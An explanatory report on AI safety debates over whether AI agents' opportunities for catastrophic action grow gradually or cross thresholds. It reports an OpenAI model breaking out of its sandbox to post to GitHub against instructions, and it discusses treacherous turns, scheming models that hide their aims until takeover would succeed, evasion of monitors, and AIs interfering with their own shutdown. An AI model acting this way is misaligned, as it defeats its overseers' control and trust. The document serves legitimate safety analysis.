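# Do AI systems' opportunities for catastrophic action grow gradually or in jumps?

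## What an opportunity for catastrophic action is, and what growing in jumps would mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a payment account. Developers and their customers keep letting agents do more, which increases the harm an agent could cause, whether or not it ever would. AI safety researchers disagree about how this potential harm will grow. Some expect it to grow in small steps, so that problems appear while they are still minor. Others expect at least one point at which a modest increase in access makes a catastrophe possible.

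A software company might deploy a coding agent in four stages. At first, the agent proposes changes to a repository, the files that make up a program, and an engineer reviews them before they take effect. Some weeks later, the company gives it an internet connection, then a cloud budget for renting computers by the hour, and finally permission to start other agents and divide the work among them. The underlying model stays the same throughout.

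With the repository alone, an agent that wanted to cause harm could hide a flaw in the code and hope the reviewer missed it. With the connection, it could send passwords out and bring tools in. With the budget, it could run programs on machines that nobody in the office watches, and with other agents to direct, it could produce more activity than the team has time to read. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues proposed in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* that an advanced agent should have to ask a human before using similar powers: going online, spending money, creating new copies of itself and running code.

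### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Capability is what a model has the skill to do when it has the means, and it stays the same throughout the example. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a policy report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) use the word for the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, when testers draw out its best work and give it enough resources. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports the account of the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who hold that a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

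Propensity is what a model tends to do when it could take several actions. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that usually refused requests for harmful text. Users who tricked it into complying showed that it had been able to write such text all along.

Opportunity is what a system's situation would let it achieve if it tried, given its skill and the safeguards around it. Capability is defined similarly, except that it assumes ideal means instead of those the system actually has. In another example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model in cold storage is still capable of chatting but has no opportunity to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats three conditions as necessary for humans to lose control of an AI system: it must have the capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people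 must deploy it where it can find or gain the opportunity.

Affordances are the tools, resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with two systems and a social media site. One system can load and read the site but isn't authorised to publish, while the other is authorised to publish but has no connection to the site, so neither can post. Bengio and colleagues use "access" for what the *Playbook* calls affordances, and "permissions" for authorisations such as executing code, making payments or opening accounts. They add a further factor, criticality, which is the importance of whatever the system acts on. The coding agent's four stages matter far more if the repository holds the control software of a power grid than if it holds a restaurant's booking page.

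These terms do not have settled meanings. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses "capabilities" to mean the actions a system can carry out with the tools it has, so an agent that gains a browser gains a capability. In this report, that agent gains an opportunity. A claim that "capabilities jumped" may therefore mean that the model improved or only that it gained access to more tools.

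Stix and colleagues sort losses of control into three classes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Here, catastrophic action means action that falls into the upper two classes. The lowest class, deviation, includes an AI system that deleted a database against instructions and an OpenAI shopping agent that bought an item when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. The middle class covers harms that are severe but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost, and the top class covers permanent harm to humanity as a whole. Of the 12 scenarios in the literature that were concrete enough for them to plot, eight fell into the middle class and four into the top one. An agent with access to a repository has many opportunities for deviation but, except in very unusual repositories, almost none for catastrophe.

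### Four quantities that the debate runs together

Granted access is the set of affordances and permissions that people deliberately give an AI system. It is the easiest quantity to know because someone approved it, and rollout plans list it.

Reachable access is everything the system could obtain by combining the access it was granted with what its developers left open by mistake, including people it could persuade. The idea comes from Sharkey and colleagues, who distinguish what a system can do with its present affordances from what it could do with those it might still acquire. In their milder example, a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator. In the more serious one, a system confined to a single terminal persuades its developers to connect it to the internet.

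OpenAI saw a real instance with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The company had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it.

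Although the old models and the new one were granted the same access, they could reach different things. Reachable access therefore depends partly on skill and persistence, and it can widen even when nobody grants anything new. Holding the model fixed, as in the coding example, removes that complication, but the list of grants is still not a good measure of opportunity, because a stage that looks minor on paper may connect the agent to something that nobody remembered was open.

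The chance that a harmful attempt would succeed depends on the model's access and on whether the attempt could get past monitors and the people who would respond. After the GitHub episode and others like it, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the session. Such a monitor lowers the chance of success without removing any of the model's tools, so a company that widened access while tightening its monitoring might leave that chance unchanged.

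Stix and colleagues combine access and success in one concept, a "state of vulnerability", which begins once a system has, or could acquire on its own, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. Because a system either has "enough" or doesn't, the concept assumes a threshold and so can't be evidence that one exists. They also allow that loss of control may be a "creeping problem", with no moment that anyone could identify in advance as the point when control would be lost.

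The last quantity is the chance of success that the system believes it has. "Believes" here refers only to the estimate, explicit or not, that guides its choice of action. A misaligned system, one pursuing aims that its developer did not intend, would act on that estimate if it weighed its prospects at all, and the estimate could be too high or too low. An overestimate would probably lead to an early attempt that fails visibly. If the system underestimates its chances, it holds back even after it could have succeeded, and its overseers may take its inaction as evidence that it is aligned. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, so a system might also misjudge its chances by mistaking a real opportunity for a staged one.

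### Continuous, steep and discontinuous

Whether growth is smooth or broken depends on what it is measured against. For one model of fixed skill, a graph can plot the chance that a given catastrophic attempt would succeed against the model's access. The curve is continuous if the company can make the rise between two stages as small as it likes by making the increase in access small enough. It is discontinuous at a point if any increase in access across that point, however small, raises the chance by at least some fixed amount. A continuous curve can still be steep, with most of the rise occurring over a short range of access. A threshold is a point at which a small increase in access produces a large increase in opportunity, whether the curve is steep there or discontinuous.

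A harmful plan's chance of success can rise steeply without any break in the curve. Suppose the plan needs ten independent steps to go right, and wider access improves the odds of each. If each step succeeds half the time, the plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts (0.5 to the tenth power). At 70% a step it succeeds about 3% of the time, and at 90% about 35%. A company whose stages of access fall at 50% and 90% would see the plan's chance of success go from about 0.1% to 35% in one move. If it added stages at 60%, 70% and 80%, it would pass through roughly 0.6%, 3% and 11% on the same curve. These numbers are invented, and the independence of the steps is a simplification. A real agent can often retry a failed step, and a single good safeguard may block several steps at once.

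Measurements of skill can produce the same illusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews tests on which language models seemed to leap from failure to success. Part of the explanation is that a test that counts only completely correct answers can turn steady progress on the parts into a late and sudden rise in the total. Sparse sampling also contributes, because a smooth trend can look broken when it is drawn from five models spread over many orders of magnitude of scale. Two of the most dramatic leaps in the review, by GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and by GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, each came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training computation. Still, the paper acknowledges that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. This seems right for opportunity too, since an action that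 needs ten steps may do no harm if only nine are completed.

Access also tends to increase in discrete steps. A company can grant some kinds of access in small increments, for example by restricting an agent to a list of approved websites or capping its spending at ten dollars, but the right to change live software without review is harder to divide. Because nobody can grant such a right in infinitesimal steps, it matters little in practice whether the ideal curve has a break in it. A developer needs to know how large the change is between one stage and the next, compared with what its staff could notice and repair. The DeepMind paper's conditions for tolerating sudden gains in skill apply fairly well to access too: a surprise is tolerable if it does not take a system from completely incapable to reliably capable in one step, if such surprises are rare, and if each is confined to a narrow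 area.

The paper's central assumption carries over less well. It assumes that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data, but explicitly does not assume that they will rise smoothly over calendar time. Forecasters define continuous progress differently. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a definition from the research group AI Impacts, under which progress is continuous when a new observation fits the trend that one would have extrapolated from past data. Its author, writing under a personal byline, points out that a predictable trend can still be very fast, and that predicting a dangerous situation does not make it safe. None of these claims concerns access, which a model can gain suddenly even if its skill has grown evenly, for example by receiving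 an administrator's password.

### What a staged rollout assumes

Developers rely on gradual growth when they use a staged rollout, in which they widen a system's users, permissions or autonomy in steps and take each step only if the last went well. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* applies this reasoning to successive systems rather than to steps in one system's rollout, arguing that in a "continuous world" the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, objected that the page subtly tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

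The internal model that reached GitHub shows how staged rollout can work. OpenAI had given it to a limited group under monitoring, saw behaviour that its tests had missed, paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use. This kind of learning depends on each stage resembling the next in which harmful actions the system could reach, how likely they would be to succeed, and whether anyone could catch and reverse them. The number of users may triple without making the stages less comparable. But the coding agent that behaved well with a repository and a reviewer never had a catastrophic option to turn down, so its record there is better evidence of its care with code than of what it would do with a budget and a hundred subordinate agents.

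OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" and accepts that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. Sharkey and colleagues want audits before every proposed expansion of affordances because, they argue, a sudden jump in how widely a system is distributed is also a sudden jump in what it can do.

How far a developer can trust one stage to resemble the next depends on how opportunities grow, and there are three main positions on this. On the gradual view, opportunities grow in small steps, and a misaligned system would fail in small, visible ways well before it could do anything irreversible. On the one-crossing view, even if opportunities grow gradually, there is a first moment when an attempt to disempower humanity would succeed (a decisive strategic advantage), and no earlier stage can test what a system would do then. On the several-thresholds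 view, a model copying its own weights to outside computers (self-exfiltration), a company delegating AI research to its AI agents (the handoff) and AI gaining the power to overcome humanity are separate thresholds, and some catastrophic harms require crossing none of them.

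## The view that opportunities grow gradually and failures show up early

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, makes the fullest recent case for the gradual view in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) and the long exchange of comments that followed. The book he discusses, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods. Barak shares some of the book's fears and sees no reason to think AI will be safe by default. But he objects to the hard line the book draws between current AI and superintelligence, because he expects systems to pass through everything in between.

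An online supplement to the book compares safety testing to trying out a co-worker called Bob as the mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Barak replies that there would be many generations of Bobs, holding real jobs with real consequences. The early ones would do an intern's work, and later ones would move into junior and then senior positions, managing teams of other Bobs. Eventually one might become the actual mayor of a town, and then run a province. A disaster could come without warning only if all the Bobs seemed perfectly helpful through every promotion until the last one was given control of a country. Barak calls this logically possible but highly unlikely, because he thinks people would have seen a series of increasingly large failures along the way.

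In his more formal version of the argument, AI companies produce a sequence of models, M1, M2 and so on, each somewhat more capable than the last and used in a wider range of settings. Along the way they meet safety problems A1 to An, and what they learn from these has to carry over only to the next problem, An+1. For example, a company does not have to go straight from stopping its model from giving out drug recipes to preventing a takeover of the world.

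### What the argument assumes

One of the two premises about opportunity is that the autonomy and scope of AI systems grow in small steps. Barak points out that today's assistants handle short, well-defined tasks, and he expects the length of those tasks to grow from minutes to hours, days and months. He bases this on a graph from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, which he reads as showing that the length roughly quadruples each year. In hacking, he expects AI to match a top human expert of 2025, then a top team, and only later the best-equipped states.

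The METR graph, however, provides evidence about skill but little about access. The size of the steps also depends on the rate of growth. If task length doubled every four months instead of every six, it would grow eightfold in a year instead of fourfold, and the gap between models would be twice as large for a company that released one a year.

The other premise about opportunity is that takeover is not one event. It would require several abilities, for example in cybersecurity and biology, and Barak expects models to develop these at different stages. An AI could also do many bad things before it could take over the world. This is a good reason to expect early warnings, since a model that can break into computers but do little else can already cause visible damage.

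It is a weaker reason to expect the chance of takeover itself to rise smoothly. Suppose a takeover needs three independent abilities, and a system would succeed nine times in ten at two of them but only one time in twenty at the third. Its overall chance of success is about 4%. If the third ability then catches up with the others, the chance rises to about 73%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one weak ability can keep the overall chance low until late. Lacking anything else the plan requires, such as a budget or a network connection, could have the same effect.

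The remaining premises concern propensity, the tendency to act covertly and pursue unintended goals. Barak thinks this tendency would change continuously between generations of models. It might grow, shrink or stay the same, but researchers could observe it well before superintelligence. He finds it hard to believe that a model would acquire this tendency, care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors, and therefore wait covertly for a later generation to act. In the book's fictional disaster, an AI called Sable turns dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 processors. Barak objects that such a run would be small compared with all the computation before it, and he doubts that one extra step would suddenly make a model misaligned.

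He adds that OpenAI researchers have already observed some tendency towards covert behaviour in existing models and are working on it. This shows that tests can detect the tendency in models that hide it badly, but not how much the tests miss.

The last premise is about concealment. Barak argues that a model with covert aims would have to hide them successfully every time, at a stage when it could not yet do other tasks with perfect reliability. As the number of copies and of companies running comparable systems grows, it becomes more likely that some would be caught, even if each made a sound calculation about when to act. If a model had one chance in a thousand of giving itself away in each job, it would get through a thousand independent jobs unnoticed about 37% of the time, and through ten thousand about once in 22,000 attempts.

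But copies of one model are not independent, because they share the same weights and will mostly make the same choice in similar circumstances. A model can also hide an intention most easily by doing its assigned work well and waiting, which takes much less skill than a covert operation. Barak's point about reliability therefore applies less strongly to models with a reason to hold back than to models that act on their aims early.

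The two pairs of premises support different parts of the argument. Gradual growth in opportunity limits how much damage the next failure can do, while gradual change in propensity makes it likely that developers will see a failure. If access jumped, developers might have no time to act on a warning. They might also get no warning, even with plenty of time, if a misaligned system hid its aims.

### The defenders improve as well

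Opportunity also depends on the safeguards around a system. Barak expects these to improve, because as AI becomes more powerful, people can use it to strengthen society's defences and advance research on controlling AI systems. By the time a model can attempt an attack that would have succeeded in 2025, the defences may be strong enough to stop it.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible*, develops this point in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms's reply to her review. She calls taking over the world a "two-place function", meaning that success depends on both the system and the world it faces, so no level of intelligence guarantees it. Collier expects a wide range of capability in which AI outperforms human experts but still cannot overcome humanity alone. What happens within that range depends heavily on how people respond, both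 on their own and with other AI systems. She doubts, for example, that a superintelligence could design a biological weapon entirely by thinking, because the biologists she consulted expected such work to need many slow real-world experiments.

If she is right, greater skill alone may add little to a system's opportunities while it lacks access to laboratories, money or willing helpers. That supports the gradual view as long as those things are hard to get. But a company or government that supplied them could sharply increase the system's opportunities without changing the model.

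In the same exchange, a defender of the book takes Harms's side, arguing that Sable's abilities differ from those of earlier systems mainly in degree, and that AI systems have repeatedly got around safeguards their developers trusted. Collier replies that if the difference is one of degree, studying the earlier failures should help to contain the later system. She grants that past errors are a reason for great care, but says that supervision has also worked in many cases.

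### The continuous view as company policy

OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a single jump. It now holds a version of the gradual view and describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On the old view, it made sense to treat weak systems with more caution than their apparent power called for, and the company initially held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI now favours releasing systems, a practice it calls iterative deployment, reasoning that real use reveals threats and gives society time to adapt.

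OpenAI has slightly changed its account of its past. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an earlier version that calls the caution over GPT-2 "disproportionate" and says that OpenAI did not release the model. The later version calls the caution "outsized" and says that the company "initially" did not release it. Miles Brundage had accused OpenAI of rewriting its history in the post, Fortune reported.

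OpenAI accepts that this policy has limits, because the risks of some future models may be unacceptable even after weighing the benefits. It might then test a model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed while withholding the AI itself. Each of these restricts a system's opportunities while its capability keeps growing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise commits the company to significantly changing its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifts. Neither document provides a way to measure when that point has been reached.

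OpenAI kept to this policy after its long-running model broke out of a sandbox to post on GitHub. In its July 2026 account, OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode fits Barak's prediction well because the failure was real, fairly minor and early enough for the company to respond. But the upload was public, so the episode is poor evidence about how soon anyone would notice a model that was trying to avoid attention. OpenAI warns that the failures its tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks.

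### MacAskill and the period before superintelligence

The philosopher Will MacAskill reached a similar view in his review of the book on X. Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports MacAskill's objection that the book's argument needs a sudden jump in capability, but disputes that reading. MacAskill thinks the crucial period lies between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. During that period, researchers could use each generation of AI to help align the next, so humans would never have to align a superintelligence unaided.

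Rob Bensinger of MIRI took this as a call to race ahead and answered it in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MacAskill's response shows that someone who expects gradual progress can still be very worried. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and has elsewhere given his own range as 1–10%. He wants society to have the option of slowing AI development, and he supports government monitoring of AI companies' computing power.

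MacAskill also expects a "massive acceleration" once AI takes over AI research. His best guess is that three to five years of progress at current rates would then happen in one year, and he gives a 10–20% chance to something much larger. Under his best guess, a company that released a model every three months would make nine to fifteen months of progress at today's rate between releases. Models would still arrive one after another, but people would have much less time to find a failure, understand it and change the next model. MacAskill goes back and forth on the present pace of development, but he leans towards thinking that some speeding up now would be mildly good, partly because it would spread the later acceleration over a longer period.

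Bensinger doubts that the extra time would help much. If companies raced ahead, he expects that humans and AI systems below superhuman level would make "basically none" of the progress needed in alignment. The AI would be either as confused as its users or capable enough to see that helping them was against its interests. He also argues that a model's practical power may not grow steadily even if its abilities do.

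MacAskill answers that Bensinger has to show why all such work would be insufficient, including work done with the help of near-human AI in the time gained by keeping that AI under control. Collier makes the same demand of the book, since she claims only that humanity might be fine because progress will be gradual. Both replies are effective against a prediction of certain doom. But a company that wants to treat one stage of a rollout as evidence about the next needs a stronger claim, that failures will appear in time and that it will learn the right lesson from them.

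Paul Christiano, the researcher who did most to popularise the idea of gradual AI progress, has not been certain of it. Bensinger recalls that in 2018 Christiano gave a sudden takeoff a 30% chance. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he did lose it. He was estimating the chance of a jump in capability, not how AI systems' access will grow.

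### Objections to relying on early failures

Noticing a failure does not fix its cause. Bensinger complains that AI companies usually wait for a mishap, find an easy local patch and carry on until the next one. He gives the example of models that researchers had carefully trained to refuse certain requests, but that complied when users switched to Portuguese. Such a patch also makes later evidence less reliable, because the company sees fewer failures and takes this for progress when it may only have removed the symptom it was measuring.

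Barak largely concedes the point. He says people might explain the failures away or fail to deal with them as they grow. He does not think alignment will succeed by default, and he expects that if humanity fails, it will have had many chances and missed them all. He is thus predicting only that people will be able to see the failures, not that they will act on them. He does not name in his post a failure serious enough to justify stopping, so developers could treat each failure as the kind of setback to expect under the gradual view.

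Another commenter on Barak's post suggests that current safety methods are continuous "in probability, not continuous in failure size". Training might make harmful behaviour rarer without limiting how bad the remaining cases could be. Growing opportunity would then raise the chance of a very large failure, and people might see few medium-sized ones first. Barak replied that he wasn't sure he fully understood this, and repeated that he would expect the size of AI-caused harms to climb exponentially on a path towards extinction. Small steps between models do not guarantee that smaller failures will come first, as he forecasts, because a system with wide access can cause a large failure on its first serious error.

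Some critics doubt that the lessons of A1 to An would apply to An+1 at all. One asked Barak whether work on problems such as users tricking a model into breaking its rules would really inform the separate problem of a model that tries to take over once it can. Barak rejected this division, answering that there is no single "Game Day" because models are already in use and their scope keeps growing. The critic also noted that some training methods look good on a small scale but go wrong when developers push them harder. Barak agreed that things can change with scale, but thought that researchers would notice the change if they kept measuring.

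His answer makes the steps smaller but doesn't show that the problem stays the same kind of problem. A developer could study a hundred cases of agents deleting files against instructions, and none of those agents would have had a chance to escape oversight. On the one-crossing view, there is always at least one step that gives AI systems a new kind of harmful option.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the premise about concealment. He thought researchers would probably be able to study scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. But in a comment on Barak's post, he described a case where they would struggle. In this case, schemers cooperate across generations, all those above a capability level X can hide reliably, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could learn from schemers below X, but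 their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. Close to X, they could not tell whether a new technique had removed the scheming or had only taught the model to hide it better. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but he still expected useful results from current and upcoming models, perhaps including the discovery that the problem is getting worse and has no good solution yet.

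Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario AI 2027, agrees with most of Barak's picture, including that progress will be fairly continuous, but he thinks it will be fast. He does not expect an incident in which an AI schemes against its company, takes over a data centre and is then caught and shut down. If such incidents happened repeatedly before the first successful takeover, he would agree that developers had several opportunities to learn. Barak answered that the scenario's timelines were too aggressive. Because several companies are releasing models in quick succession, he expects the difference between one model and the next to be smaller.

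He did agree with AI 2027 that a world without competition, where a company used its AI only internally, would be risky. Much of his case depends on models working in the real world, where many people can run into their failures. Internal use can also produce warnings, as it did at OpenAI in 2026, but only staff of the company that wants to use the model are in a position to notice most of them and decide what to do.

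## The view that one crossing matters however gradual the approach

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how an AI's good record could be worthless as evidence of safety. Suppose developers keep a new system in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well there. A system with harmful aims would behave well too, if it was clever enough to see that its release depended on behaving well. It would cooperate while it was weak and pursue its own aims once nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this change a treacherous turn.

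He imagined it coming after years of reassuring experience. Early self-driving vehicles crash and early military drones fire on the wrong people, but better AI makes such accidents rarer, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. That is true of every system used so far, but it could be false of the first system able to defeat its makers, and the accident figures would not show the change.

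The turn doesn't have to begin with deception. In another of Bostrom's cases, an AI has the goal of pleasing its project's sponsor. At first it does this by being useful, the only way it can. Later it works out that it could please the sponsor far more by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain. Its goal is the same, and it may have had nothing to hide, but it has a new option. In Bostrom's case the option comes from greater intelligence, but it could also come from new access, such as control of a surgical robot.

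### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares build their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on a similar divide. At first, an AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. Once it is powerful enough, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, quotes the central passage in his review of the book.

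*A Closer Look at Before and After*, the book's online supplement, applies the distinction to groups of AI systems as well as to single ones. Some people propose building several superintelligences that would police each other. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody could test this arrangement under real conditions either, until its failure would be fatal.

The boundary between Before and After is a level of opportunity, so it does not depend on how fast an AI reaches it. If the chance that a takeover would succeed rises from near zero to near certainty, whether gradually or in jumps, some systems will be past the boundary, and their good conduct will matter in a way that no earlier system's did. Yudkowsky said this explicitly in a comment under Barak's review. He places the gap between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that kills the observers, and argues that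 crossing it continuously does not remove the need to generalise from one side to the other. He complained that some readers keep interpreting this as a claim about a sudden takeoff or a single dominant AI.

One participant in that discussion asked what could change gradually between having no need to get alignment right and having exactly one chance. The probability that an AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone is a better candidate than the number of chances, since it is hard to picture an AI that kills everyone only if developers fail to align it three times.

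Another participant showed how that probability could rise smoothly and still produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over grows by one percentage point a day, and it will try once it believes the chance has reached 23%. Its developers see nothing unusual for 22 days, and on the 23rd it makes an all-out attempt. If they can trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it tries on day 18 instead, when its real chance is 18%. The developers will probably survive, and can then study an AI that has shown its aims.

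Whether they get a warning without a trick depends on how long the AI waits before acting. An AI that acts on a 23% chance of success fails about three times in four, while one that waits for a 95% chance fails about one time in twenty. Waiting is risky if the AI expects its developers to replace it with a successor that has different aims, so it might gamble on a 10% chance. A gradual rise in opportunity therefore makes early failures more likely, as Barak says, provided that some misaligned systems act while their odds are still poor.

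### Bob's trial as dictator

In the supplement's example, people try out their co-worker Bob as mock dictator of a town before deciding whether to make him dictator of the country. The promotion would not make him more intelligent, but it would let him order the army to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election. As mock dictator, he could only abuse pretend powers in front of townspeople who could beat him up and refuse him the real job. Bob would behave well in the town if he were decent, but a sensible would-be tyrant would do the same.

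How much the trial reveals depends on how well a would-be tyrant can control himself. As an invented example, suppose that a fifth of candidates would abuse real power, that decent candidates pass the trial 99 times in 100, and that would-be tyrants pass 95 times in 100. If Bob passes, the chance that he is a tyrant falls only from 20% to about 19%. If tyrants failed half the time, one pass would lower it to about 11%, and ten independent trials would nearly rule it out. Barak disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how often misaligned AI systems would reveal themselves. He expects them to slip often, because they are imperfect at everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the dangerous ones will see no reason to misbehave until it would work.

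The series of real jobs that Barak imagines for Bob would be a much better test, since a corrupt mayor can steal real money. But the province can remove a mayor, and the country can remove a governor. Nobody can remove Bob from the last job, which was not true of any earlier one.

Yudkowsky offers a plainer comparison in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) (ASI is artificial superintelligence). You can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten. The same person, without becoming any cleverer, might repay the ten dollars and steal the billion because they can judge when stealing is worthwhile.

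### Why a staged opportunity may not settle it

Developers could try to make a weak AI believe that it was in a position to take over, and train it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares see two problems with this. The method works only on AIs that developers can still fool, but the training has to hold in AIs that they can't. Being told that you have a weapon also differs from building one yourself and understanding it in detail. They accept that a good enough theory of cognition might let researchers read an AI's mind and predict what it would do with a real chance to take over. But researchers would have developed that theory by studying earlier AIs, and an AI's mind may change a lot as it grows into a superintelligence or designs its own successors.

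Much of this reasoning is about growing capability, and the argument is somewhat weaker when only access grows. A company that gives more access to a model it already has can study the same model that will face the real catastrophic option, rather than a weaker one. But it still can't safely give the model that option in a test. This remaining obstacle is the safe-to-dangerous shift, the difference between a test that must limit harm and a deployment that can't limit it as far. Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument about access and intelligence growing together, and companies usually increase both.

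### Space probes

A first attempt can also fail when no person or machine is waiting for a chance to act. Adler notes that engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars before a spacecraft enters its atmosphere. The engineers who built the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars, seem to have missed something.

Yudkowsky describes in more detail the loss of an earlier probe, the Mars Observer, which NASA launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown other probes, and could test parts in vacuum chambers, but none of its tests reproduced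 eleven months of slow leakage in space. The voyage was entirely continuous, but that did not prevent the loss.

Adler points out that NASA can try again after a failure for some hundreds of millions of dollars and a few years' work, whereas a failed attempt to control a superintelligence might kill everyone. He also considers getting more attempts by detecting early that alignment has failed and switching the system off before it can escape. But the detection scheme would have to work the first time it mattered. Adler is torn about this objection. He feels that some such scheme should add robustness, but he wouldn't want to rely on one when the stakes are so high.

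A fault can disable the means of fixing it, as happened with the Viking 1 lander. Engineers on Earth could fix the lander's faults by sending it software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including one to repair the damage. A company that relies on retraining or shutting down an AI has the same weakness if the AI's failure includes interfering with either.

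Viking 1 is also evidence for the other side, because it had landed safely and worked on Mars for six years before that update. Barak complains that the book describes accidents in space and at nuclear reactors but never the missions that came home or the reactors that ran without trouble. A list of failures shows that knowledgeable engineers can fail at something they get to try only once, but not how often they do.

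Yudkowsky's wartime example has a similar gap. France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortifications, in 1929. In 1940 German forces came through the Ardennes forest, where French commanders had expected to have time to respond. The invaders crossed the border one unit after another, but France had no time to learn from the first and rebuild its defences before the next arrived. Commenters pointed out that Germany's plan was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. Knowing that someone has only one chance helps us judge how serious a failure would be, but not how likely it is. A misaligned AI might also get only one chance, if people could prevent a second attempt, though one commenter doubted that they would.

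### America and Australia

A critic in the discussion under Barak's review accepted that the period when mistakes are survivable differs from the period when they are not, but said the two might be alike in the respects that matter. The critic's analogy was that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic concluded that an argument as abstract as Yudkowsky's can't show that the risk of a failed generalisation is high.

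This is logically correct. Any two situations differ in countless ways, and most of the differences are harmless. But engineers have good reason to expect the machine to work in Australia, because they know what it depends on. Mains electricity is 120 volts in America and 230 in Australia, so an appliance made only for the American supply may burn out, but the manufacturer can check this in advance. Nobody has a comparable understanding of what an AI's good behaviour depends on. If it depends partly on the AI having no realistic chance of success, the change from Before to After removes that condition.

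Another participant made this reply in terms of incentives. To them the situation seemed obviously new, because an AI that could confidently take over has a reason to turn on its developers that a weaker one mostly lacks. The participant admitted having little further argument and wondered whether the two sides had different intuitions. The incentive matters only if the AI wants something that taking over would help it get. Otherwise, gaining the ability to take over might make no more difference to it than a move to Australia makes to most machines.

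Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of physics to show that overwhelming evidence from one range of conditions can mislead us about another. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in many fields, but would fail for a payload travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. A regulator who refused to approve such a launch because of Mercury's orbit would have been right, even though the refusal would have seemed unreasonable. But Newton's mechanics also carried over to most of the new uses that engineers found for it, so the example doesn't show whether past success with AI will carry over to new conditions.

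### Learning enough before the first try

Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), separates two claims that are often made together. The first is that there will be a first critical try, which he ties to the first time AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage. (He distinguishes four kinds, depending on whether the systems act alone, together or separately.) From then on, people depend on what the AI chooses to do, because they can no longer count on it being unable to take over. The second claim is that people can't learn enough beforehand, in lower-stakes settings, to be confident that it will choose well.

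The first claim is not frightening by itself. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who wrongly assumes it contains no deadly poison can't learn from the mistake, but people reasonably drink anyway because the chance of poison is tiny. Humans have also succeeded at difficult technical projects the first time, such as landing on the Moon. Carlsmith says that they generally do this by learning what they need to know in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough.

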